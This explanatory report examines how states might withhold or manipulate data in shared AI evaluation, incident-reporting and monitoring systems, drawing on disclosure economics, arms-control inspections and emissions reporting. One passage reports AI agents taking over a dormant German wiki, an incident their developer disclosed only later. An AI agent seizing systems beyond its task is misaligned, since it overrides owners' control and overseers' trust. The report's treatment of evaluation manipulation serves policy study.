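# How states can withhold or manipulate data in shared AI evaluation and monitoring, and how far safeguards can prevent it

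## What shared AI evaluation and monitoring systems are and what states supply

AI evaluation means testing an artificial intelligence model, the trained program inside a product such as a chatbot, to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Much of this testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. The tasks might be chemistry exam questions or staged break-ins to a computer network. AI monitoring means continually collecting facts about AI in the wider world, such as accidents, misuse, investment and the amount of compute in each country. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run models, and the chips and data centres that supply it.

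Several governments now run AI institutes, public bodies that test models and develop better ways of testing them. Examples are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies build most of the leading models, so an institute usually needs a developer's cooperation to test one. Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and run.

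A shared system is an arrangement in which several states put AI test results, model access, incident reports or statistics into a common pool or comparison. The compiling body is the organisation that collects the contributions and publishes the comparison. The people who supply the data can avoid an embarrassing comparison in two broad ways, withholding and manipulation. Withholding means not supplying data, supplying only part of it, supplying it late, or barring others from collecting it. Manipulation means changing data, definitions or test conditions so that the reported result differs from the true one.

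How much harm withholding or manipulating data could do depends on what states supply. In late 2026, they supply less than one might expect. Companies, newspapers and public databases provide much of the material.

### The systems in late 2026

The closest thing to a shared testing system is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the United Kingdom coordinates it in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

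Members have run three joint tests. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third and largest, which tested AI agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Singapore led one half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. France and Kenya contributed new tasks, while Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's annotations of the English material. Six countries translated the tasks into their own languages and graded the results. There were about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The other half covered hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models through two public benchmarks, and institutes from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to read the transcripts. The United States is not among the listed participants.

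Participants had little reason to cheat in that exercise. The organisers cared more about improving methods than about the results, and they identified the models only as Model A to Model F, so no developer or country stood to look bad. A joint test that named its models would give participants more reason to cheat.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished *Best Practice*, its first guidance for evaluators outside government. It covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers, but not tests of agents, which the third joint exercise had tried. Two of its points matter for comparing results across borders. First, evaluators should always grade outputs the same way but may need to prompt models differently, since a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do. Second, they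 should watch for contamination, a model's exposure to benchmark questions or answers during training, which raises its score without raising its ability. *Best Practice* suggests keeping questions or answers private to prevent this.

UK AISI reported that members agreed in February 2026 that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but left open what evaluators should share and what they should withhold. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute has since argued for maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators would withhold, for example, test data on biological weapons or working methods for breaking a model's safeguards. Some withholding therefore has a legitimate reason, so a gap in the data is poor evidence of bad faith by itself.

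National interest is openly present in the Network too. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI seeks practices there that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This is not improper, but it means that a body compiling the members' information could not treat them as disinterested suppliers, even though they are all partners.

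The United Nations has a different kind of body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members sit as independent experts, drawn from all five UN regions, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. On 1 July 2026 the panel published its *Preliminary Report*, in which it warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Its next annual report is to inform a UN dialogue in May 2027. The panel assesses evidence, so it depends on what others have measured and released. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, it said the institutions needed for independent assessments of capability and risk "remain embryonic".

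The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs several systems. One is a voluntary reporting framework, which it built at the request of the G7 group of large economies. Companies and other organisations answer questions on how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, 25 reports came out in 2025, and another 31 arrived between June and September 2026 under a simplified second version. The rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* require each organisation to declare its answers accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not check whether the answers are true, although they may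 remove an organisation from the list if they learn of inaccuracies.

The OECD also counts AI incidents, but companies and states do not supply the data directly. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a pipeline that starts with a commercial feed of more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models identify events in which AI caused harm (incidents) or plausibly could have (hazards), and label each by country, type of harm and severity. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and it acknowledges that published cases are probably only a subset of those that occur.

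This makes the count hard to interpret. Media-reported incidents and hazards rose from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, a summary of a speech by the organisation's head. The rise may reflect both more harm and more news coverage, and the two cannot be separated using these figures alone. A country whose newspapers report little about AI failures will look safe. Direct reports could help, and the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for them. But it also lets countries tailor their responses to domestic policy and law, and each adjustment makes national totals a little less comparable.

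Country indices turn this kind of material into rankings. The best known, the *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), compares 36 countries on 42 indicators. Users can change the weight of each indicator, so a country's rank depends partly on the weights they choose. Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024) explains that the indicators are openly available ones, such as journal articles, private investment and AI laws. Stanford therefore does not need governments to submit data. The OECD has an index for its member countries, built on 28 indicators, and OECD (2026) describes how its compilers estimate missing values.

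The newest arrangement is also the least defined. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a channel through which the United States and China would tell each other about AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what a notification would contain. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel in similar words and also did not define an incident, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, by 17 November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what steps would follow an alert. The two governments also plan to exchange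 practices for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, which is a much smaller commitment than exchanging test results.

| System | What goes in | Who supplies it | Is supply voluntary? | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network joint tests | Tasks, translations, test runs, grading | Government institutes and other participants from member states | Apparently; members took different parts and the US is not listed in the third test | Other participants, for some of the work |
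| UN scientific panel | Expert assessment of existing evidence | 40 independent experts | The panel's public description mentions no duty on states | The panel itself |
| OECD company reporting framework | Answers about risk management | Companies and other organisations | Yes | OECD staff, for eligibility, completeness and working links only |
| OECD incident monitor | News reports | News outlets, through a commercial feed | The OECD does not ask states | Language models sort the reports; the OECD does not verify them |
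| Stanford country index | 42 openly available indicators | Stanford's team gathers them | Stanford relies on open data | Stanford's team selects and weights the indicators |
| US–China incident channel | Warnings of serious incidents | The two governments | Terms not public | Neither side has named a checker |

Gaps in membership matter as much as gaps in checking. China is not in the International Network, although according to the UN panel's figures its institutions produced 35 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 13 from the rest of the world. India and Russia are not members either. None of the three belongs to the OECD, so its country index does not rank them. The US–China channel excludes everyone else, including Britain, France and the EU. The UN panel has the widest reach, but an expert's seat on it does not commit their government to supply anything.

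### The path of one number

Suppose an institute wants to publish the success rate of a company's model on hacking tasks. Four parties handle the number. The opportunities described below to withhold or manipulate data are possibilities, not accusations.

The developer first decides whether the institute gets the model, how soon, and in which version. Refusal and delay are forms of withholding. Handing over a version that behaves differently from the one on sale would be manipulation, and so would training the model on the benchmark's questions to raise its score. This contamination also happens by accident, because public benchmarks circulate online. A government can also press the developer to cooperate or not to. The developer loses most of this power with an open-weight model, since the institute can download its own copy, but contamination is still possible.

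The government institute then runs the test, and the settings it chooses can change the results. In the joint hacking test, the institutes first agreed on common settings: ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, and a "temperature" of 0.7, which controls how random a model's answers are. When they varied the settings, Model F's accuracy fell as the temperature rose, while Model E's barely changed. An institute that wanted Model F to look weak could raise the temperature and still report every result truthfully.

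Leaving out tasks can also raise a model's score. Faults in the test computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the two models failed, and UK AISI sensibly advises evaluators to consider excluding tasks on which such faults repeatedly cause failure. If a model solves 40 out of 100 tasks and faults affected 13% of its 60 failures, excluding those 8 tasks raises its score from 40% to about 43%. If faults affected 40% of its failures, excluding those 24 tasks raises the score to about 53%. Either an honest or a dishonest evaluator could exclude these tasks, and a reader could not tell from the published percentage alone which had done so.

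Grading also leaves room for manipulation. In the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks, the two models used as judges disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages the models were more lenient than the humans. Participants graded in their own languages, which makes sense, but foreign colleagues may struggle to check their work.

The institute may then send its figure to the compiling body or withhold it. It could also send only the favourable runs, or send everything after the deadline. The compiling body chooses which results to pool, how to weight them and how to handle gaps. Filling gaps with estimates is normal statistical practice, but it can reward countries for withholding data. For example, a country whose true score on an indicator is 20 out of 100 gains by not reporting it if the formula fills the gap with 45.

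The last stage is the published comparison, where the meaning of a figure can change even if the number stays the same. For example, The Indian Express quoted a sentence in which the UN panel put 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest-known clusters in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere. The newspaper's paraphrase turned these into shares of "global AI computing capacity". Nobody falsified the figures, but the paraphrase left out "largest-known", which matters a lot because the count excludes any data centre that a company or government keeps secret.

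Incident reports take a shorter route, from a company to its government and then to the other government, and the first step may well be the most restrictive. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy analyst at a consultancy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for passing them on. Without domestic reporting, a government could keep all its commitments and still have no reports to send.

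A recent case involving OpenAI illustrates how deciding what counts as a reportable incident can affect what gets disclosed. The company acknowledged some incidents involving its agents only after third parties had made them public, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). In one incident, agents took over a dormant German wiki, and Reuters reported that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It has since begun to publish regular reports. The case is not evidence of how states behave, but a government could similarly claim that it had concealed nothing because an event fell below the reporting threshold.

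### Whether a state has falsified data

UK AISI's account of the third joint test and the OECD's descriptions of its company framework and incident monitor include no case in which a state was shown to have falsified data in a shared AI system. This is weak evidence of honesty, because states had little to gain by cheating in the joint test, the company framework and the monitor do not take their data from governments, and there is no public record of a message sent through the US–China channel. Most of the evidence that states misreport comes from older shared systems in economic statistics, vaccination, anti-doping and arms control, where governments themselves supply figures that can count against them.

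## Why a government would withhold or falsify data

A government may withhold or falsify data for four reasons. It may want a better place in a ranking, for prestige or for the investment that could follow. It may want to avoid blame for an accident, or the regulation that a bad figure would prompt. It may want to protect its own secrets or those of its companies. Or it may have no figure to give, because nobody in the country has taken the measurement. The last is hardly a motive, but outsiders may be unable to tell it from the others. The difference matters because money and training help a government that cannot measure, but they do not stop a government from hiding a bad result.

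### Rankings as pressure

Most research on how rankings influence governments concerns economics and the quality of government, not AI. Cooley and Snyder (2015) noted that governments are now rated on nearly everything, from corruption to the security of nuclear materials. Kelley and Simmons (2019), in their *Introduction* to a set of studies of such ratings, argue that ratings influence governments mainly through repeated comparison, which makes governments worry about their reputation. A yearly ranking is harder for a government to wait out than a single bad report.

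The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, provides some of the best evidence. The Bank first published the underlying data in 2001 and added the ranking a few years later. Its staff explained in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that, on average, reforms sped up once the Bank publicised the rankings. This is only a correlation, and governments may have had other reasons to reform. Earlier studies had also linked good rankings to more investment, but they could not separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the conditions it was meant to measure. The 2019 paper therefore included an experiment that varied the information shown to professional investors, and it found that the ranking itself changed how they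 judged a country's opportunities.

Some leaders made the ranking an explicit goal. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced in 2006 that he wanted the country in the top ten by 2010. India had several ministries work on improving its rank, and Prime Minister Modi copied the Bank's tactics within the country to put pressure on officials. Doshi and colleagues note that some indicators were specific enough to reflect on a particular minister or department. An official well below the head of government may therefore have the strongest reason to improve a figure, and the head of government might know nothing about it.

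The study shows governments changing their rules, which is very different from falsifying numbers. Choosing a reform because it will count in a ranking may be cynical, but it is legitimate. However, a ranking that rewards reform also rewards a government that changes only its numbers, which is usually easier.

The pressure is probably weaker in AI so far. Stanford's country index gives governments few figures to falsify, though a government could raise its count of AI laws by passing more. The pressure would grow if money came to depend on the results, as it did with Doing Business. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used some of that report's indicators in awarding funds.

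Governments may also object to a ranking in good faith. According to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *Alexander Cooley and Jack Snyder Release New Book Ranking the World*, rankings always involve value judgments, choices of method and implicit political agendas. A government that refuses to take part in a ranking it considers biased may be right about the bias and also glad to have a reason to refuse.

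### Blame, and figures that nobody has

A country can benefit from ranking near the top of a table, but reporting a serious AI accident mostly brings its government awkward questions and calls for new rules. Comparing countries by the number of incidents they report also penalises those that look hardest for them. Suppose two countries each have 100 serious incidents in a year, and one detects 80 while the other detects 20. If both report everything they know, the country that detects more looks four times as dangerous.

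Companies face a similar temptation. *The Kind of Silence* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2022) describes investors' worry that managers will withhold moderately bad news in the hope that things improve, and disclose it only when they might become legally liable. In the paper's mathematical model, managers who always report what they learn earn a premium because investors interpret their silences less negatively. A government that regularly reported small AI incidents could earn similar trust in months when it reported none. But some managers in the model rationally stop being candid after a while, so a good record gives only some reassurance about the next report.

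The most innocent reason for a gap in the data is lack of capacity. Testing an advanced model takes skilled staff, compute and usually the developer's cooperation, and a country without an AI institute may have no results to share. But a government can also choose not to collect data. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter, in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, model companies that must pay for a system to measure their own risks. The companies disclose only if both the risk and the cost of measuring it are low enough, and a legal duty to disclose may not make them disclose more. By the same logic, a ministry that expects an embarrassing number of AI accidents could decline to fund a count, then truthfully tell the compiling body that it has no data.

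### Why silence should give a state away

A well-known argument in economics implies that withholding should not work. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman who knows how good a product is and a buyer who does not. The salesman can conceal facts but cannot misreport them, and the buyer can tell when something is missing. Milgrom proves that the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer. He credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

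Suppose every state has a true score between 0 and 100 on an AI safety test, with all scores equally likely. Each state knows its own score and wants outsiders to think that score is as high as possible.

1. At first, only states that score above 90 report. The silent states then average 45, so outsiders assume that any silent state scores about 45.
2. A state that scores 80 loses by being taken for a 45, so it reports. So does every other state above 45.
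3. The silent states now lie between 0 and 45 and average 22.5, so every state above 22.5 reports.
4. The average of the silent states falls to about 11, then to below 6, and so on, until only a state that scores zero has nothing to gain from reporting.

Economists call this unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains it with the example of students deciding whether to reveal their grades. The rounds need not take place, because each government can work out in advance how they would end.

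Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable one reported. If a compiling body let states choose three benchmark results each to submit, it should expect them to submit their best three and assume that the results they withheld are no better than the third-best.

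The unravelling argument depends on outsiders assuming that withheld data is unfavourable. If the body compiling the data instead fills gaps with a middling estimate, states whose actual results are worse than that estimate gain by withholding them, and unravelling stops even if individual readers are suspicious.

### When some states cannot report

Unravelling also fails when silence has an honest explanation. As Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter recount, Dye showed in 1985 that when managers might have no information, those with good news disclose it and those with bad news keep quiet. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the analysis in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Managers with bad news can pass as uninformed because those who really are uninformed cannot convincingly prove it.

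The same scores show how much room this leaves. Let *q* be the share of states that cannot report, and assume that being unable to report has nothing to do with a state's score. States that can report do so if they score above a cut-off of 100*t*, and otherwise stay silent. As fractions of 100, the states that cannot report average 1/2 and the states that are hiding average *t*/2. The silent group contains a share *q* of all states that cannot report and a share (1 − *q*)*t* that are hiding, so its average is

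[*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*t*²/2] ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*].

A state exactly at the cut-off does equally well by reporting or staying silent, so its score *t* must equal that average. Rearranging gives

(1 − *q*)*t*²/2 + *qt* − *q*/2 = 0,

and the positive solution is *t* = √*q* ÷ (1 + √*q*). With *q* at 0.5 the cut-off is about 41, and with *q* at 0.1 it is about 24. The table gives the results for 100 states.

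| Share that cannot report | Cut-off score | States that report | Silent because they cannot report | Silent because they are hiding a low score | Chance that a silent state is hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29 | 50 | 21 | 29% |
| 25% | 33 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 10% | 24 | 68 | 10 | 22 | 68% |
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 1 | 9 | 90% |

How strongly silence suggests concealment varies by row. When half of all states cannot measure, about seven in ten silent states are silent for that reason, so accusing any one of them would probably be a mistake. When only a tenth cannot measure, about two in three silent states are hiding something. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) makes the general point that, for a given cut-off, the more likely someone is to have information, the more their silence looks like concealment.

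Helping states to measure at first increases the number that hide their scores. That number rises from 21 to 25 as the share that cannot report falls from 50% to 25%, because more states now have a low score to conceal. But the cut-off below which states hide their scores also falls, so those with middling scores start to report them. In reality, countries that cannot test AI models may also tend to be the ones that would score badly. That would lower the average score of the silent group, so fewer states would gain by hiding.

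A body compiling the data could respond by scoring every missing result as zero. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) partly supports this approach. Even when some firms may have no information to disclose, there can be an outcome in which no firm withholds strategically, provided investors assume the worst about any firm that discloses nothing. But the firms with no information then get nothing. Applied to states, the rule would give a country with no AI institute the same score as a country with a disastrous result.

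All of these models also assume that whatever a state reports is true. Milgrom justifies the assumption with product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws, and Smith with audits and the threat of lawsuits. Shared AI systems offer much less assurance. The OECD, for instance, does not check whether companies' answers to its reporting framework are true. Where nobody checks, a state that scores 20 can report 70 instead of admitting its score or staying silent. Treating silence more harshly could then lead states to falsify results they would otherwise have withheld, at least where the gain from a false figure exceeds the penalty for falsification multiplied by the chance of being caught.

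### Secrets and the price of access

A state with a true figure may still have an honest reason to withhold it, because publishing it can reveal something useful to a rival. Smith traces this version of the argument to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983), who added a loss from disclosure. Suppose that reporting sets a state back 10 points. It reports only if its score minus 10 is higher than the average score of the silent states, so the cut-off is 20. In general, the cut-off is twice the loss, and once the loss reaches 50 points, no state reports.

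Proving when a figure was measured can also be costly. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), if certifying the age of an observation costs anything, holders of recent observations certify them and holders of old ones stay quiet. AI models change quickly, so there is some reason to suspect that an undated test result is out of date.

The theory only loosely predicts what real companies do. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, note that measures of how much firms stand to lose to competitors do not consistently predict whether they disclose. In their model, where investors interpret disclosures imperfectly, firms sometimes disclose more when disclosure costs them more. A claim that a government or company had to withhold data to protect commercial secrets therefore needs evidence specific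 to that case.

In AI, disclosure may do the most harm to the states with the most impressive results. A government whose model is exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks may not want rivals to know. Smith describes 1990 research by Wagenhofer in which firms disclose only moderate values because they fear that good news will provoke a harmful response. A state that withholds results from a test of dangerous abilities could therefore have a highly capable model, even if readers take its silence as a sign of weakness.

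Giving an inspector access is riskier still for a government, because the inspector sees much more than one number. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states, one that might secretly build weapons and one that wants to check. In their model, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the inspected state will not try it. It must also reveal little enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned by attacking or building weapons of its own.

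Suppose the inspecting state needs at least a 60% chance of catching a violation, but any access that gives more than a 40% chance would dangerously expose the inspected state. Then no level of access works, even though both states would prefer an agreement to an arms race. If access became dangerous only above 70%, any level that gave a 60% to 70% chance would work. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

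The severity of the trade-off depends largely on what other secrets an inspection could expose. Coe and Vaynman contrast a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites, with a country where the military owns them and the government conceals much of public life. Inspections endanger the second country more, which gives secretive governments a stronger reason to refuse them. But that reason comes partly from their own secrecy, and it does not entitle them to a lower standard of proof. Democracies face this problem too. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because it feared they would reveal military weaknesses.

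Civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, but that these uses are easier to distinguish for some technologies than for others. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, compares missiles in fixed silos, which are large and distinctive, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A big AI data centre falls between the two, because its buildings and power supply are easy to see, but the chips inside may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

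Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare every training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might want to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. According to the War on the Rocks article, the monitor could then also learn:

- how quickly the country can mobilise compute, and where its bottlenecks are
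- which sites support national-security work
- how a leading AI company organises its most valuable process.

Even a stream of harmless-looking summaries might reveal how often a company runs experiments, and a rival could store the summaries and analyse them later with better AI. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this trade-off between verification and secrecy the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. Among other practices, they recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Technical methods may also let a state prove a narrow claim without revealing other information.

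The security argument is much stronger against some requests than others. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre could expose military work. Publishing a model's score on an ordinary safety benchmark reveals far less, so a government would find it harder to justify withholding the score on national security grounds.

### Security or embarrassment?

Outsiders can badly misjudge why a state refuses inspections, as they did with Iraq. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were continuing. They knew Iraq was good at hiding things, so the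 lack of direct evidence did not reassure them.

They had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. It also hid most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The same government had therefore obstructed outsiders at one time to hide weapons and at another to protect itself.

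Asking a government why it withheld data does little to show whether it is protecting a military secret or avoiding embarrassment. A government with a real secret cannot prove it without giving the secret away, and one that is merely embarrassed can make the same claim. Often a government has both motives. Britain, for example, feared exposing weak forces, which would have been embarrassing as well as a security risk. Likewise, if an AI test showed that a government's systems were easy to break into, publishing the result would humiliate the government and help its enemies.

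An observer can still look for patterns. A state that only wanted to avoid embarrassment would have no reason to withhold good results, so one that withholds good and bad results alike is more likely to have some other motive. It is also a good sign if a government decides what it will publish before anyone knows the results, or agrees to a narrower check that would protect the secret it says it is worried about. Timing can also be evidence of withholding. Jung and Kwon suggest that if investors learn bad news elsewhere and managers then produce figures showing that things are not quite so bad, the managers have probably been withholding information. An observer could draw the same inference about a government that released a mediocre safety score days after an outside laboratory published a terrible one. But the government might have run its own test only in response to the laboratory's,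 and even if it already had the score, the timing would not show why it had withheld it.

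## Withholding data and restricting access

A government can withhold data in at least six ways. It can stay out of a shared system, leave fields blank, report late, classify what it knows, submit only its favourable results, or stop its companies from giving foreign evaluators access. Most of these look alike in the published comparison, appearing as a gap or not at all, so readers can easily misinterpret them.

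### Staying out

A country that never joins a shared system is missing from its comparisons, and readers may mistake the best of the members for the best in the world. For example, if the International Network published safety scores for its members' models, the table might contain no Chinese models. Readers could not conclude from it that the top model was the safest in the world or that Chinese models were unsafe.

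A member can also leave a reporting system. In February 2026 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), under which developed countries report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the formal notice, United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). But a country that leaves may still be compared with others. In October 2026 a UN report found that the United States was the only major economy whose emissions had risen dramatically in 2025, according to KJZZ's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026). The US government added a statement that it did not endorse the analysis and had not commented on it.

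Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions fairly well from energy data and modelling. They can also test open-weight AI models, but they cannot test unreleased models or count accidents that companies don't disclose. A state could therefore hide much more by staying out of a shared AI monitoring system than by staying out of emissions reporting.

### Leaving fields blank

Developed countries had until 15 April 2025 to file that year's emissions inventories, which are detailed national counts of greenhouse gases by source. The United States has the only empty row in the convention's table, UNFCCC's *National Inventory Submissions 2025* (2025). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had produced the US inventory for nearly three decades, did not respond when reporters asked whether the new one was merely late, according to E&E News' *Trump admin silent as UN deadline passes for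 reporting GHG emissions*.

The inventory did exist, and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, obtained it through a freedom of information request and put it online. It ran to 2023 and put that year's emissions about 2% below 2022 and 17% below 2005, according to CBS News' *The EPA didn't release its annual U.S. greenhouse gas emissions report*. A reader who took the blank row as a sign of rising emissions would have been wrong, although the country was still far from its 2035 target. It is unclear why the agency withheld the inventory. The Trump administration objects to UN climate work as a whole, which could explain the blank at least as well as embarrassment about the figures.

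Lyon (2026), in *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas*, wrote for EDF that the agency had missed a second year and appeared not to have started on the 2026 inventory. A records request can uncover a finished document but not one that nobody has written, so a government hides more by ceasing to measure than by refusing to publish its measurements.

Lyon also wrote that Russia had failed to file in 2025, but the UNFCCC table shows a Russian inventory dated 19 April, four days after the deadline. Australia's is dated 30 May. On 16 April the rows for Russia, Australia and the United States would all have been blank, and nobody could have told from the table which would stay blank.

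### Reporting late

When a figure is late, the body compiling the data either leaves a temporary gap or keeps the old figure, and readers who see the old figure may assume that nothing has changed. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for American facilities to report their 2025 emissions from 31 March to 30 October 2026. The agency said the extension would give flexibility while it worked on new rules, and it had already proposed to end reporting for 46 source categories. It later seemed to be preparing another postponement, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. Outsiders can find it hard to tell repeated delay from the end of a programme. In AI, a result that arrives seven months late may describe a model few people still use.

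A more suspicious interruption followed an explosion at a Russian missile-testing site on 8 August 2019, which killed five employees of the state nuclear corporation. Outside analysts concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia hosts seven stations that monitor the air for radioactive particles for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reported that only two of the seven were sending data by 13 August. Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues". TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that by 20 August the stations at Peleduy and Bilibino had resumed transmission and were sending the readings they had missed. At least some of the data were therefore delayed rather than lost.

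According to Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress calculated that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to go quiet independently within days of each other. This doesn't establish that Russia switched them off, because a shared fault could also have silenced them. If each of the seven stations is out of action 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, at least five are out together on about 6 days in a million. But if all seven rely on one communications link that fails 1% of the time, they are all out together on at least 1 day in 100.

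A single broken link would not explain the dates very well, because Dubna and Kirov stopped transmitting on 10 August and Bilibino and Zalesovo on 13 August, according to The Independent. The CTBTO's simulation also showed the plume from the explosion reaching Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August. This is good reason to suspect that Russia switched off the stations, but it is not proof. Even if Russia did switch them off, its motive would be uncertain. Pollack suggests that it might have wanted to avoid embarrassment at home, or to stop foreigners from working out the engine's design.

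If Russia was trying to hide the accident, it largely failed. Its weather service later published a list of radioactive isotopes which confirmed that nuclear fission had occurred. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher quoted in Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019), said the global network of nuclear sensors was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. AI has no comparable network, and an accident inside a data centre would not send material across a border for other countries to detect.

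Russia also argued that the rules did not require it to share information. Its deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary and that the CTBTO had no mandate over weapons development. A separate convention obliges Russia to notify other countries of some nuclear accidents, but Russia said the convention did not apply because the facility was not for peaceful uses. Either government in the US–China incident channel could make a similar argument.

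### Classifying data

When a government classifies a test result and keeps it to itself or a few allies, readers of the comparison may assume that no test took place. In January 2026, British minister Kanishka Narayan was asked in a written parliamentary question whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model's absence from UK AISI's publications is therefore weak evidence that the institute has not tested it.

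Governments can classify the rule for which models they examine, as well as what they find. A US executive order provides for the government to preview some advanced models before any other partner receives them. A classified threshold determines which models qualify, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Outsiders who see that a model was not previewed cannot tell whether it fell below the threshold or its developer declined to take part. In August 2026 US senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to restrict access to models, including by foreign nationals. They requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). That format would also suit test results, since a government could publish how many models it had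 tested and in which categories, and keep the dangerous details in the annex.

### Submitting only favourable models or regions

Selective reporting may leave no visible gap. Suppose a country has four regions of equal size, and the AI systems in their hospitals diagnose patients correctly 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% of the time. The national figure is 70%. If the government submits data from only its two best regions, the comparison shows 85%. Both regional figures are true, but a reader who assumes they represent the whole country would be misled. A government could do the same with models by submitting its safest one and leaving out the one that most people use.

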